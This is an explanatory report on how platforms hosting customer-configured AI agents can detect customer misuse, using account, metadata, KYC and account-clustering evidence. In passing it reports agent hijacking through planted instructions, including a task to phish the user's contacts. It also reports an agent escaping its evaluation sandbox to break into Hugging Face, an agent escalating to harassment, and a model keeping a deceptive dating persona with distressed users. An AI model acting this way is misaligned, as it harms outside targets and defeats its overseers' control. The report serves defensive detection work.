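# Detecting customer misuse on platforms that host customer-configured AI agents

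## Who is involved and what the platform can see

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as sending an email, searching a database or booking a courier. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", the code that gives the model its tools. A business no longer needs to write that code, because several companies host agents for large numbers of customers. The customers supply the instructions, connections and data, and the host runs the agents.

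Most customers use their agents for ordinary, useful work, but some use them for fraud, spam, intrusion or deception. Customer misuse is harm of this kind that a customer intends or knowingly allows, and carries out through its agent. The host runs the machines on which the misuse happens, but often it isn't allowed to read the text that would prove it, or has promised not to. It then has to rely on other evidence, such as who opened the account, what the agent did and how often, and who complained. How well this evidence can substitute for reading the text depends first on what each party can see.

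### One workflow, from trigger to outside action

A furniture shop, for example, wants to stop answering delivery questions by hand. It becomes a customer of a platform, a company that hosts agents which its customers configure and run. The shop writes a page of instructions for its agent and connects it to the shop's order database, a courier's booking service and a text-message service. It also sets a trigger that starts a run whenever somebody writes in the shop's chat window. A buyer writes that nobody will be home on Thursday. The buyer is an end user, a person who uses what the customer has built. The platform starts a run and passes the instructions and the message to the model. The model then makes four tool calls, to look up the order, check the courier's free slots, book Saturday and send a confirmation text. Two outside companies have now acted on the agent's requests without anyone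 at the shop being involved.

Now suppose the shop is a front. Its owner loads 40,000 phone numbers and rewrites the instructions so that the agent tells each person that a parcel is waiting and a small customs fee is due. The text-message service is the same as before. The people who receive the messages are targets, meaning outsiders whom the agent's actions harm. Targets usually have no account on the platform and no idea that it exists.

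Researchers have used other names for these parties. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) calls the company that operates the system and serves it to users the deployer, and points out that some parties can see much more than others. The deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while the courier in the example sees only the requests that reach its own booking service. The deployer could also see all of the agent's inputs, but may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy.

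*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower arrangement, in which the customer runs the agent on its own machines and only the calls to the model reach the company that hosts the model. That company, which the paper calls the vendor, can log each prompt and answer against an account, but it cannot see what the agent then does with the answers. A platform that hosts the whole agent can also see the tool calls. If the platform rents its model from another company, the evidence is divided between the two.

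### Four causes of a harmful action

Suppose the customs-fee texts come from the account of a shop that has traded honestly for ten years. The owner may have turned to fraud, which would be customer misuse. There are three other explanations, and they all look the same to the target.

Somebody may have stolen the shop's keys (the strings of characters that software uses to log in), which is called account takeover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, lists what a thief gains from stolen keys: something to resell, computing at the owner's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. The hacktivist's tool rotated among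 the keys so that its traffic blended with that of the rightful owners.

An agent may also misbehave because of instructions planted in something it read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants instructions in data that the agent will take in, such as an email, a file or a web page. The attack works because the model receives its trusted instructions and the untrusted data as one combined input. CAISI's experiments date from January 2025 and used a model that is now long out of date, so the success rates (11% for the strongest standard attack, 81% for one devised against that model) are only of historical interest. One of the planted tasks is still instructive, because it would have made the user look like a phisher to anyone who saw only the outgoing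 mail. It told the agent to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

Finally, the agent may have acted against its instructions, or gone well beyond them, with no outsider involved. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company telling its agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates to harassment. Real cases have been more serious. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was evaluating it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

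In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort AI risks partly by which actor has bad intent, because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad AI systems. In misuse, they write, "the user is an adversary". NIST makes the same distinction but focuses on the other risks. In its notice, it asks for advice on planted data, backdoors and uncompromised models that misbehave, and expressly excludes the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

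In the three innocent cases, the platform can call the shop, which wants to know about the problem and can help investigate. The shop can check its own records, confirm that it never bought a list of phone numbers, replace its keys or repair its instructions. In customer misuse, the customer is the adversary, so the same call warns the offender. The offender also wrote much of the evidence, including the company name, the stated line of business, the agent's instructions and the tool labels, and can change one thing at a time until the alarms stop. A detection method that relies on the customer's help can therefore work very well for stolen keys but be useless for customer misuse.

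The boundaries between these cases are not always clear. An end user may abuse an honest customer's product, but if the customer finds out and lets the abuse continue, it becomes customer misuse. A dishonest customer who is caught also has a strong incentive to claim theft or hijacking.

### The kinds of evidence

A platform can rank what it holds by how far it must look into the customer's affairs.

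A platform can see its customers' account and payment details, which it needs for billing. These include names, email addresses, cards and login locations. OpenAI classes them, along with usage statistics, as "system data", which it defines as data that contain no customer content. Account and payment details are easy to check and to fake. In one of Anthropic's cases, somebody opened an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. The account turned out to be a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

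The platform also has to store the agent's configuration, which consists of its instructions, connected tools, triggers and schedule, because the agent could not run without it. Some of this is close to administrative data, such as the list of connected tools, which reveals little. The instructions are closer to private text and may include the customer's pricing rules or legal strategy.

Execution metadata show which tools an agent used, when, how often and with how much data, but not the content. For the honest furniture shop, they would show a few tool calls per conversation, mostly in the evening. For the fraudulent one, they would show 40,000 text messages and no order lookups. This difference is large but doesn't prove fraud, because a shop that had to recall a dangerous cot would produce much the same metadata.

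Content is the text and files in prompts, model outputs, tool inputs and tool results. It is usually the most revealing evidence about a single action and always the most intrusive to collect. A platform can keep the results of a classifier, an automated model that scores text for signs of misuse, even when it no longer has the text. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, and Anthropic keeps such results to enforce its usage policy even where it has agreed to keep no prompts or answers.

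Reports from outside do not fit the ranking because they take nothing from the customer. The target already has the message, phone number or server log, but cannot link it to the customer's account. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a romance-scam agent may talk to hundreds of people, each of whom sees a single persona and nothing of the company behind it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that even a technically skilled target can have this problem. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, but the two were connected only when the investigations came together. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company to contact.

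### Why platforms do not read everything

The simplest reason a provider may have no prompts or outputs to review is that it has agreed by contract not to keep them. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) term, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. Without such a term, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers must apply for ZDR, and they then take on responsibility for their own users' compliance with OpenAI's policies.

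Under ZDR, a provider can still run automated checks at the moment of processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its existing checks as working this way, one interaction at a time. But the provider can no longer compare sessions over time or across accounts. Providers also keep some data despite ZDR. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models unless the customer has a special arrangement. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first give the customer written notice, which is fair to honest customers but would also warn a customer who is misusing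 the platform.

The most important exception for hosted agents is technical. An agent that works for hours has to store its progress, so Anthropic excludes its hosted agent service from ZDR and keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. OpenAI treats its agents service similarly. A platform that hosts the whole agent therefore usually has the text, and the dispute is over who may access it. Strict ZDR matters most when the customer runs the agent itself and calls only the model, or when a smaller platform has built its product on ZDR access to another company's model.

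That second arrangement can hide abuse. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus to spread better and evade immunity. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and that used a ZDR service to hide their content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and its end users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The case shows only that customers who want to conceal their activity will buy privacy terms that help them do so.

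Most buyers have better reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports talks with more than a hundred firms, many of them in regulated industries, where rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The firms did not object to review itself, but many wanted any human reviewer of a flagged session to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared for it. They must also notify their own customers of each new company that holds those customers' data, and then amend the customers' contracts. The law does not always require deletion, though. For medical records covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, Anthropic offers an arrangement that lets it keep data with encryption, access controls and an audit log.

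According to the same document, discarding data makes misuse harder to detect. The most sophisticated misuse can run over many sessions and accounts, and a provider that cannot monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour will find it hard to spot stolen credentials. Both companies have responded with systems that monitor activity over time while the customer holds the data.

Volume would be an obstacle even if every customer consented.

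### The dating-app network

GTG-15001 is Anthropic's label for an app studio based in China. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal name for actors who abuse AI.) The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

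Users in the United States swiped through profiles in the app, roughly three in four of which were run by Claude. The rest belonged to gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, per video call and per follow on social media. These workers did what Claude could not, so a suspicious user who asked for a live call might get one. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies to the workers, who tapped one. Another model drew the profile pictures. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins.

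The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no worker was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio also deceived the app stores. One component changed the interface only while Apple or Google was reviewing the app. Each of the 20-odd versions used different internal names in its code to defeat the similarity checks that link apps to one another. A hidden browser could send payments to outside processors.

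Anthropic says it could see very little of this from the chats. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. The model answered in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but it still stayed in persona.

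An instruction never to admit to being a machine should prompt suspicion, though a companion app whose users know they are talking to software might include a similar one to maintain the fiction. GTG-15001 was deceptive because of its advertising, which appeared elsewhere. A reviewer who opened one conversation would have seen some flirtation and moved on without flagging it.

This one customer's traffic came to about 169,000 messages a day. A person who reads one message every ten seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880, so reading them all would have taken nearly sixty reviewers, none of whom would have had grounds to object. The traffic averages 36 messages a day per persona, which is unremarkable.

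Conversation content is still useful when read alongside other evidence. The dating-app scheme is obvious when the chats are set beside the app-store listings, payment routes and developer documentation that Anthropic describes. Judging exchanges one at a time fails in this case and in others in the same report. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to source goods for likely Russian defence customers through requests for quotes and supplier lookups that each seemed mundane. An Iranian spyware developer met refusals on nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but had more success by breaking the work into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Most of the dating-app accounts came through proxy networks of false accounts, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts with broader account-abuse detection, which does not depend on the conversations.

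### Precision, recall and base rate

Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical. They therefore don't show how common misuse is, and that rate affects a detector's usefulness more than almost any property of the detector itself.

Imagine a platform with 12,000 agents, of which 12 are abusive. The base rate, the share that is in fact abusive, is 0.1%. The platform has a detector with a recall of 95%, which means that 95% of abusive agents raise an alert, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which means that one honest agent in a hundred raises one too. Both figures sound excellent. The detector will catch 0.95 × 12, or about 11, of the abusive agents. It will also flag 0.01 × 11,988, or about 120, of the honest ones. Precision is the share of alerts that are right:

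precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 11.4 ÷ (11.4 + 119.9) ≈ 9%

More than ten of every eleven alerts are for innocent customers. If the platform responds to each alert by opening the customer's files, it will open the files of about 120 innocent customers to find 11 who are misusing the platform.

Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 12 would still have a precision of about 9%, because it would raise just as many false alerts on the honest majority. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 49%. Using the original detector on a riskier group, such as new accounts with unverified owners, would have the same effect if 1% of the agents in that group were abusive.

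A platform can also check each alert against a second kind of evidence. Suppose it runs a second test on only the 131 flagged agents, and this test, like the first, catches 95% of abusive agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. About 11 abusive agents and one honest one would remain, a precision of 90%. This result depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Two classifiers that read the same chats will tend to make similar mistakes, and both would have missed the dating personas. A test of where the money went would at least have been prone to different mistakes.

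## Verifying who customers are

A platform can gather evidence from outside the agent's traffic by checking passports, company registers and the people behind an account. Banks have done this for decades as part of know your customer (KYC), the rules and practices by which they verify who a customer is and judge the risk it poses. Regulators and AI companies now want to apply KYC to computing. They can copy the banks' method and draw on a good deal of evidence about how it fails.

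### How a bank checks a customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists six duties that US law places on financial institutions. To see what each can reveal, suppose the owner of the sham furniture shop applies to a bank for a business account.

To identify a customer, the bank first collects a person's name, address, date of birth and government ID number, or a company's registration papers and tax number. It then checks these against documents or independent databases. This can expose an invented person, somebody on a sanctions list, or a former customer the bank has already removed, but not a real person with a clean record who plans to act dishonestly.

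Next, the bank identifies the company's beneficial owners, the people who own or control it, even if someone else signed the forms. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. The bank collects these people's identity details too. At this step, it should find out if the shop's official director is a student who signed the papers for a fee. It may also find that the real owner was behind another account it closed last month.

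The bank then gives the customer a risk rating, based on facts such as its country, its line of business and the services it wants. The rating alone doesn't reveal abuse, but the bank uses it to decide where to focus its effort. For customers rated high-risk, the bank runs enhanced checks, asking where their money comes from and what the account is for. It may also ask for a lease or suppliers' invoices, which a fake business would have to forge.

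After an account opens, reviewers continue to compare what the customer does with what it said it would do. This step is the most likely to catch a sham shop that pays no suppliers and receives hundreds of small "customs fees" from strangers. It can also detect a change of owner or sudden activity in an account that has been inactive for a year.

If the bank cannot explain a customer's activity, it files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. Analysts there can compare the report with those from other banks, which may reveal a crime that no single bank had enough information to detect. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report, since that could warn an offender. Agent platforms have no comparable agency to which they can report suspected fraud.

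Only the last two duties deal mainly with the customer's conduct. A platform that only asks for a passport at sign-up carries out one of the six duties, and catching the furniture shop would take a different one.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

Criminals can defeat the second step with a shell company, which has no business of its own and exists mainly so that a bank account can be held in its name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find a company's real owners. In practice, authorities depend on the firms that form and sell companies to do this, because those firms meet the customer.

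Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask for identification in *Global Shell Games*. Their team posed as 21 invented consultants and, in 2010 and 2011, sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email said the sender wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons, and most asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers randomly varied the rest. The control, or "placebo", customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which the researchers chose as an obvious warning sign of terrorist financing. Other versions quoted the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

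In 22% of replies, the firm required no identity document, and in 48% it required less than the international standard, which the researchers took to be a certified copy of a government photo ID. If non-replies count as refusals, about one in twelve approaches still led to an offer of an untraceable company. But firms rarely stayed silent out of caution, since more than 90% of the silent firms also ignored a follow-up email that asked only whether they were still in business.

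The firms also paid little attention to risk, which is supposed to guide the whole system. In the international sample, 8.7% of approaches from the placebo customer led to an offer without documents, compared with 8.9% for the corruption-risk customer and 5.4% for the terrorism-risk customer. Firms were less likely to ask the corruption-risk customer for certified documents (15%) than the placebo customer (19%). Quoting the FATF rule made no significant difference, but mentioning the US tax service to American firms significantly reduced offers without documents, from 11.1% to 7.6% of approaches.

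The differences between countries are more encouraging. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about 8 in developed countries. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm offered one. Findley and his co-authors point out that several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, so firms seem to check their customers' identities when someone makes sure they do.

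The team never bought a company, so the experiment measured whether sellers asked for documents, not whether a criminal could have supplied false ones. The study is old, but the researchers repeated it in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers made without asking for documents rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers treat the comparison as tentative because the pool of firms had changed, but it shows no improvement after a decade of new law.

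One reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. Owners had to declare themselves but didn't have to prove what they declared, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity in November 2025. The United States instead narrowed its requirements in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from the ownership reports it had begun collecting in January 2024.

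### How much criminal money the rules catch

The best-known estimate of the effect of anti-money-laundering rules comes from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concludes that they have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances. According to the sums behind that figure, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. An earlier United Nations figure, cited by interest.co.nz, put the success rate at 0.2% in 2011.

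The dispute is over what this percentage measures. It counts money that authorities seized, so it leaves out fraudsters who never opened an account because the bank wanted a passport, and police cases that began with a bank's report and ended in prison but not forfeiture. Pol's own earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, describes the share of funds seized as an interim proxy for effectiveness. Suzanne Snively, then head of Transparency International in New Zealand, told RNZ (2018), the country's public broadcaster, that nobody should expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright, and that the rules had at least raised awareness of corruption.

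If deterrence were strong, however, laundering should have shrunk, and there is little sign that it has. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review of a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough, El Khoury (2026) notes that estimates of laundering are still roughly 2 to 5% of world GDP, much as they were decades ago. These estimates are imprecise, and nobody knows what the share would have been without the rules. Pol gave RNZ a better comparison. Britain applied the rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents and Australia didn't, yet Pol found no material difference in how much criminal money the two countries intercepted. This comparison tests only the effect of extending the rules to those professions, and it still counts only seizures.

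In 2019 David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), said the preventive measures expected from banks had "a 100% failure rate" and complained that they often became a box-ticking exercise.

The seizure figure is therefore useful for judging confiscation but not very useful for judging prevention. It is also a poor guide for an agent platform, which can do some good by shutting an account, without recovering any money. Firms whose income depends on signing up customers tend to do the checks badly unless someone inspects them, and this finding does apply to agent platforms because their income depends on sign-ups too.

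### Proposals for computing

Egan and Heim wanted to extend the banks' duties to companies that rent out computing power. They worried that foreign militaries and other dangerous customers could train the most capable AI models by renting chips they were not allowed to buy. Under the proposal, a provider would investigate any customer whose project approached a set number of arithmetic operations. The provider can work out a project's total from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations needed to train a model like GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of projects in 2023.

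The provider would collect the names of directors and beneficial owners and a general statement of purpose, then watch for use that didn't match that purpose. For example, a customer that said it would only run finished models might show a usage pattern typical of training a new one. None of this requires access to the customer's code or data, because the provider knows from the order how many chips the customer is using and how they connect.

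This part of the design suits a platform that has promised not to read content, but the computing threshold does not. Sending 40,000 scam texts takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a large model, and Egan and Heim's proposal does not cover running models. With hosted agents, the danger depends much more on what the agent can reach than on how much computing it uses.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule with no such threshold for its identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US companies that rent out servers and storage to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to ensure that foreign resellers do the same. The department reasoned that attackers rent American machines, carry out attacks and move to new machines before investigators catch up. Providers could get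 an exemption by showing that they had a good programme for deterring abuse. A separate part of the rule would require them to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

In an earlier consultation, companies and others told the Commerce Department that providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a payment method, with no common standard beyond that. Some predicted that competent attackers would get around any identity check, and most expected substantial costs. The law firm Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the definition of covered services "expansive" because it included proxy services and content delivery networks. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a platform that hosts agents, because such a platform sells software more than computing infrastructure.

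The rule still appears to be a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 post by a company that sells identity checks, still describes the final version as forthcoming. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

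The European Union already requires online marketplaces to identify the traders who sell to consumers through them. Under Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024, a marketplace must obtain a trader's name, contact details, identity document, payment account details and any trade-register number before the trader can sell. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products and services. The marketplace must make "best efforts" to check that the information is reliable, for example against official databases, and must suspend a trader who doesn't correct false details. It must delete the information six months after the relationship ends. Small marketplaces are generally exempt.

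This article applies to an agent platform only if the platform also runs such a marketplace, but two of its features would be useful to agent platforms anyway. It limits how long the marketplace may keep the documents, and it requires the marketplace to show buyers the trader's name and contact details. The targets of the customs-fee texts had no such details about who was behind the messages.

### Checks tied to what an agent may do

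AI companies have taken identity checks furthest in cybersecurity, because the same skills serve people who repair systems and people who break into them. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. The programme at first relied on automated identity checks, then added further levels for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

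By the middle of the year, OpenAI had three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards for tasks such as reviewing code. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer restrictions on analysing malware or confirming a suspected flaw. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could help with authorised attacks on a client's systems, but required stronger verification and tighter account controls.

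OpenAI reorganised the upper levels in August as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's own test of advanced security tasks. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model behind Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue has other uses, such as scanning code and testing patches, but nearly all the added capability for the riskiest work comes with Red. An impostor would therefore gain most from access to Red, and a mistake by OpenAI in verifying a customer would do the most harm there.

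OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that neither a verified identity nor approval for Blue gives a customer access to the specialist models. Each approval covers a particular person or service, organisation, project and model. Customers of the newer GPT-6 Cyber must also list the internet addresses they will connect from. Individuals in the programme need hardware security keys, small physical devices that prevent someone from logging in with only a stolen password.

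OpenAI monitors customers after approving them and can suspend them when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer has given each of its end users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend a single user. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation. The programme controls access to a model but not what the customer does with it. OpenAI tells customers to check each sensitive tool call against the agreed scope themselves, but a dishonest customer will not do this.

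Banks already have to identify the people who move money, and agents complicate this. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, the consultant Zor Gorelov predicts that regulators might interpret laws against money laundering as requiring banks to link every agent to a verified customer. Gorelov also warns that round-the-clock automatic transfers could confuse monitoring systems built around human habits.

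US mobile carriers require businesses that use software to send texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register themselves and the purpose of their campaigns. A sham shop would have to lie when registering or use a text service that had registered in its own name. A platform could ask for the same registration before it lets an agent contact strangers, and exempt agents that only answer a shop's own visitors.

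### What a verified name is worth

Identity checks make a ban harder to escape. The operator that ran the hidden platform for life scientists came back within days of Anthropic's ban, and a platform that knows only a customer's email address will struggle to recognise them when they return. A verified name can also connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated, and it gives police or a court someone to pursue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare know-your-customer (KYC) checks to "thin identity", which ties each AI action to a human principal. Credentials that agents show to outside services would help make that link, but they can't identify the person responsible if the account is registered to an invented person.

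Knowing who a customer is reveals little about what they intend, however. The studio behind the fake dating profiles was a real business. A thorough identity check might have kept it out because it was in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, but the same studio in a permitted country could have passed with genuine papers and run the same scheme. The full KYC procedure at banks includes continuing review, which is meant to catch such customers. That review, rather than the identity check, would detect the misuse, and it requires evidence about what the agents do.

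Determined offenders can also buy or steal a verified identity, which is worthwhile if the account earns more than it costs. Suppose a verified account costs $100 on the black market and the customs-fee scam earns $2,000 from its 40,000 texts before the platform closes the account. The scammer spends only 5% of the takings on getting past the check. If the platform limits new customers to 500 texts until they have a record of honest use, the account earns $25 at the same rate per text, and the scammer loses $75. Identity checks therefore deter much better when the platform also limits what newly verified customers can do.

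Hardware keys help protect accounts from theft, but they don't stop an owner from selling the account and key together. Relays are another weak point because verifying a reseller doesn't identify the reseller's own customers. The Commerce proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. OpenAI's end-user identifiers are a less demanding version of the same idea, but they depend on the reseller to assign them honestly.

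Honest customers bear most of the burden because there are so many more of them. On the platform with 12,000 agents, 12 of them abusive, suppose each agent has its own owner. A document check that wrongly rejects 2% of honest owners would turn away about 240 of them to stop at most 12 offenders. A bank or large manufacturer has staff to deal with a wrongful rejection, but a self-employed developer whose passport has expired may just give up. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. That should help small organisations with the cost, though they still have to prove who they are.

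Storing customers' identity documents creates a risk that they will leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A platform can reduce this risk by having a specialist verify the documents and keeping only the result and the date. But it then has less information to help it recognize a banned customer who returns under another company's name.

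The best answer to most of these objections is to scale the checks to what the agent can do. A customer whose agent only drafts text that the customer reads before using could sign up with an email address and a card. A customer who wants to text thousands of strangers would have to verify the company and its owners, and would start with a low sending limit. Payments would require the kind of checks a bank makes, and only a reviewed organisation with an agreed scope could use attack tools. Most small customers would never have to send in a passport, the platform would hold fewer documents, and the expensive checks would go to the customers whose agents could do the most harm.

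Customers can get around scaled limits by splitting their activity across accounts, a problem banks also face. When US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their money across days and accounts to stay below the threshold, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime, but banks still have to detect it. The furniture fraudster could do the same with 80 accounts that send 500 texts each, all within the limit for a new customer. To enforce the limit, the platform has to recognise that the 80 accounts belong to one person.

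## Finding accounts run by the same operator

If a platform bans one of the furniture fraudster's 80 accounts, the other 79 keep sending texts while the fraudster opens a replacement. The ban removes only about 1% of the operation. To use that account to find the rest, the platform has to work out which others have the same operator, meaning the person or organisation that really controls them.

A provider can do most of the work of linking accounts to the same operator without reading customer content. Providers keep account records, payment details and connection logs even for customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts, and software can compare these across every account. The comparison can also expose abuse that nobody would notice in one account. According to an older paper, *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, one person may create dozens to thousands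 of accounts that each look legitimate at first, so its method evaluates each cluster of accounts as a whole.

### What the accounts have in common

Someone who runs many accounts usually reuses laptops, payment cards and internet connections, because buying separate ones for each account is expensive. Each reuse links the accounts involved. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) divides these links into "hard" and "soft". Hard links are shared phone numbers, email addresses, cards, bank accounts and national ID numbers, which strongly suggest a single owner. Soft links are shared browser cookies, IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and device fingerprints (combinations of settings that tend to distinguish one machine from another). Soft links are much weaker evidence, since two strangers in the same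 café can share an IP address.

Network routes can also link a new account to a previous offender. Anthropic found that one reseller's account logged in through proxies (relay computers) that a banned "account farm" had also used.

Timing can also link accounts. If sixty accounts open within an hour on a platform that normally gains four an hour, they probably have something in common, though it may only be that a popular newsletter mentioned the platform. Accounts run by the same operator may also start and stop work together, or all switch to a new model on the same afternoon.

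Agent platforms can also link accounts by comparing how their agents are configured. A fraudster who copies one customs-fee scam agent into 80 accounts leaves 80 nearly identical sets of tools, triggers and instructions. Software can break each agent's instructions into short overlapping phrases and count how many phrases two agents share, so no person has to read the instructions. The platform is still processing private text, and its contracts have to allow that. Honest customers who start from the same published template will also match.

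### An example with six accounts

In this version of the earlier example, each of the platform's 12,000 agents has its own account. Six of the accounts, A to F, share some details. The fraudster runs A, B, C and D. E and F belong to honest businesses in a large office building where the fraudster has also rented a desk. The platform doesn't know any of this and has only the following records.

| Shared detail | Which of the six share it | Accounts that share it on the whole platform | Weight |
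|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | A, B | 2 | 3.8 |
| Device | B, C | 2 | 3.8 |
| Near-identical instructions | A, C, D | 3 | 3.6 |
| Office network | D, E, F | 120 | 2.0 |
| Card issuer | C, E, F | 1,200 | 1.0 |

*Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) uses the term "fan-out" for the number of accounts that share a detail. Details with a high fan-out should count for less, and one simple way to discount them is

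weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ fan-out)

This formula lowers a detail's weight by 1 each time the detail becomes ten times as common. The office network gets a weight of log₁₀(12,000 ÷ 120) = 2, and a detail that every account shared would get 0.

The platform now builds a graph in which each account is a point (a node) and a line (an edge) joins any two accounts that share a detail. Each line's weight is the sum of the weights of the shared details. A–B and B–C get 3.8, and A–C, A–D and C–D get 3.6. E and F share a network and a card issuer, so their line gets 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0. D's lines to E and F get 2.0 each, and C's lines to them get 1.0 each.

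To form clusters, the platform deletes every line below a threshold, say 3.5, and groups the accounts that are still connected. A, B, C and D form one cluster, even though B and D share nothing directly. E and F are left out.

Without the discount, every shared detail would count as one point, and the two honest businesses would be the most strongly linked pair, because they share two details and every other pair shares at most one. A low threshold would also cause errors. If the platform kept every line of 2.0 or more, D's rented desk would connect E and F to the fraudster's cluster. Adding up weights also overstates the evidence when details tend to occur together, as they would if everyone in the building used the bank on the ground floor.

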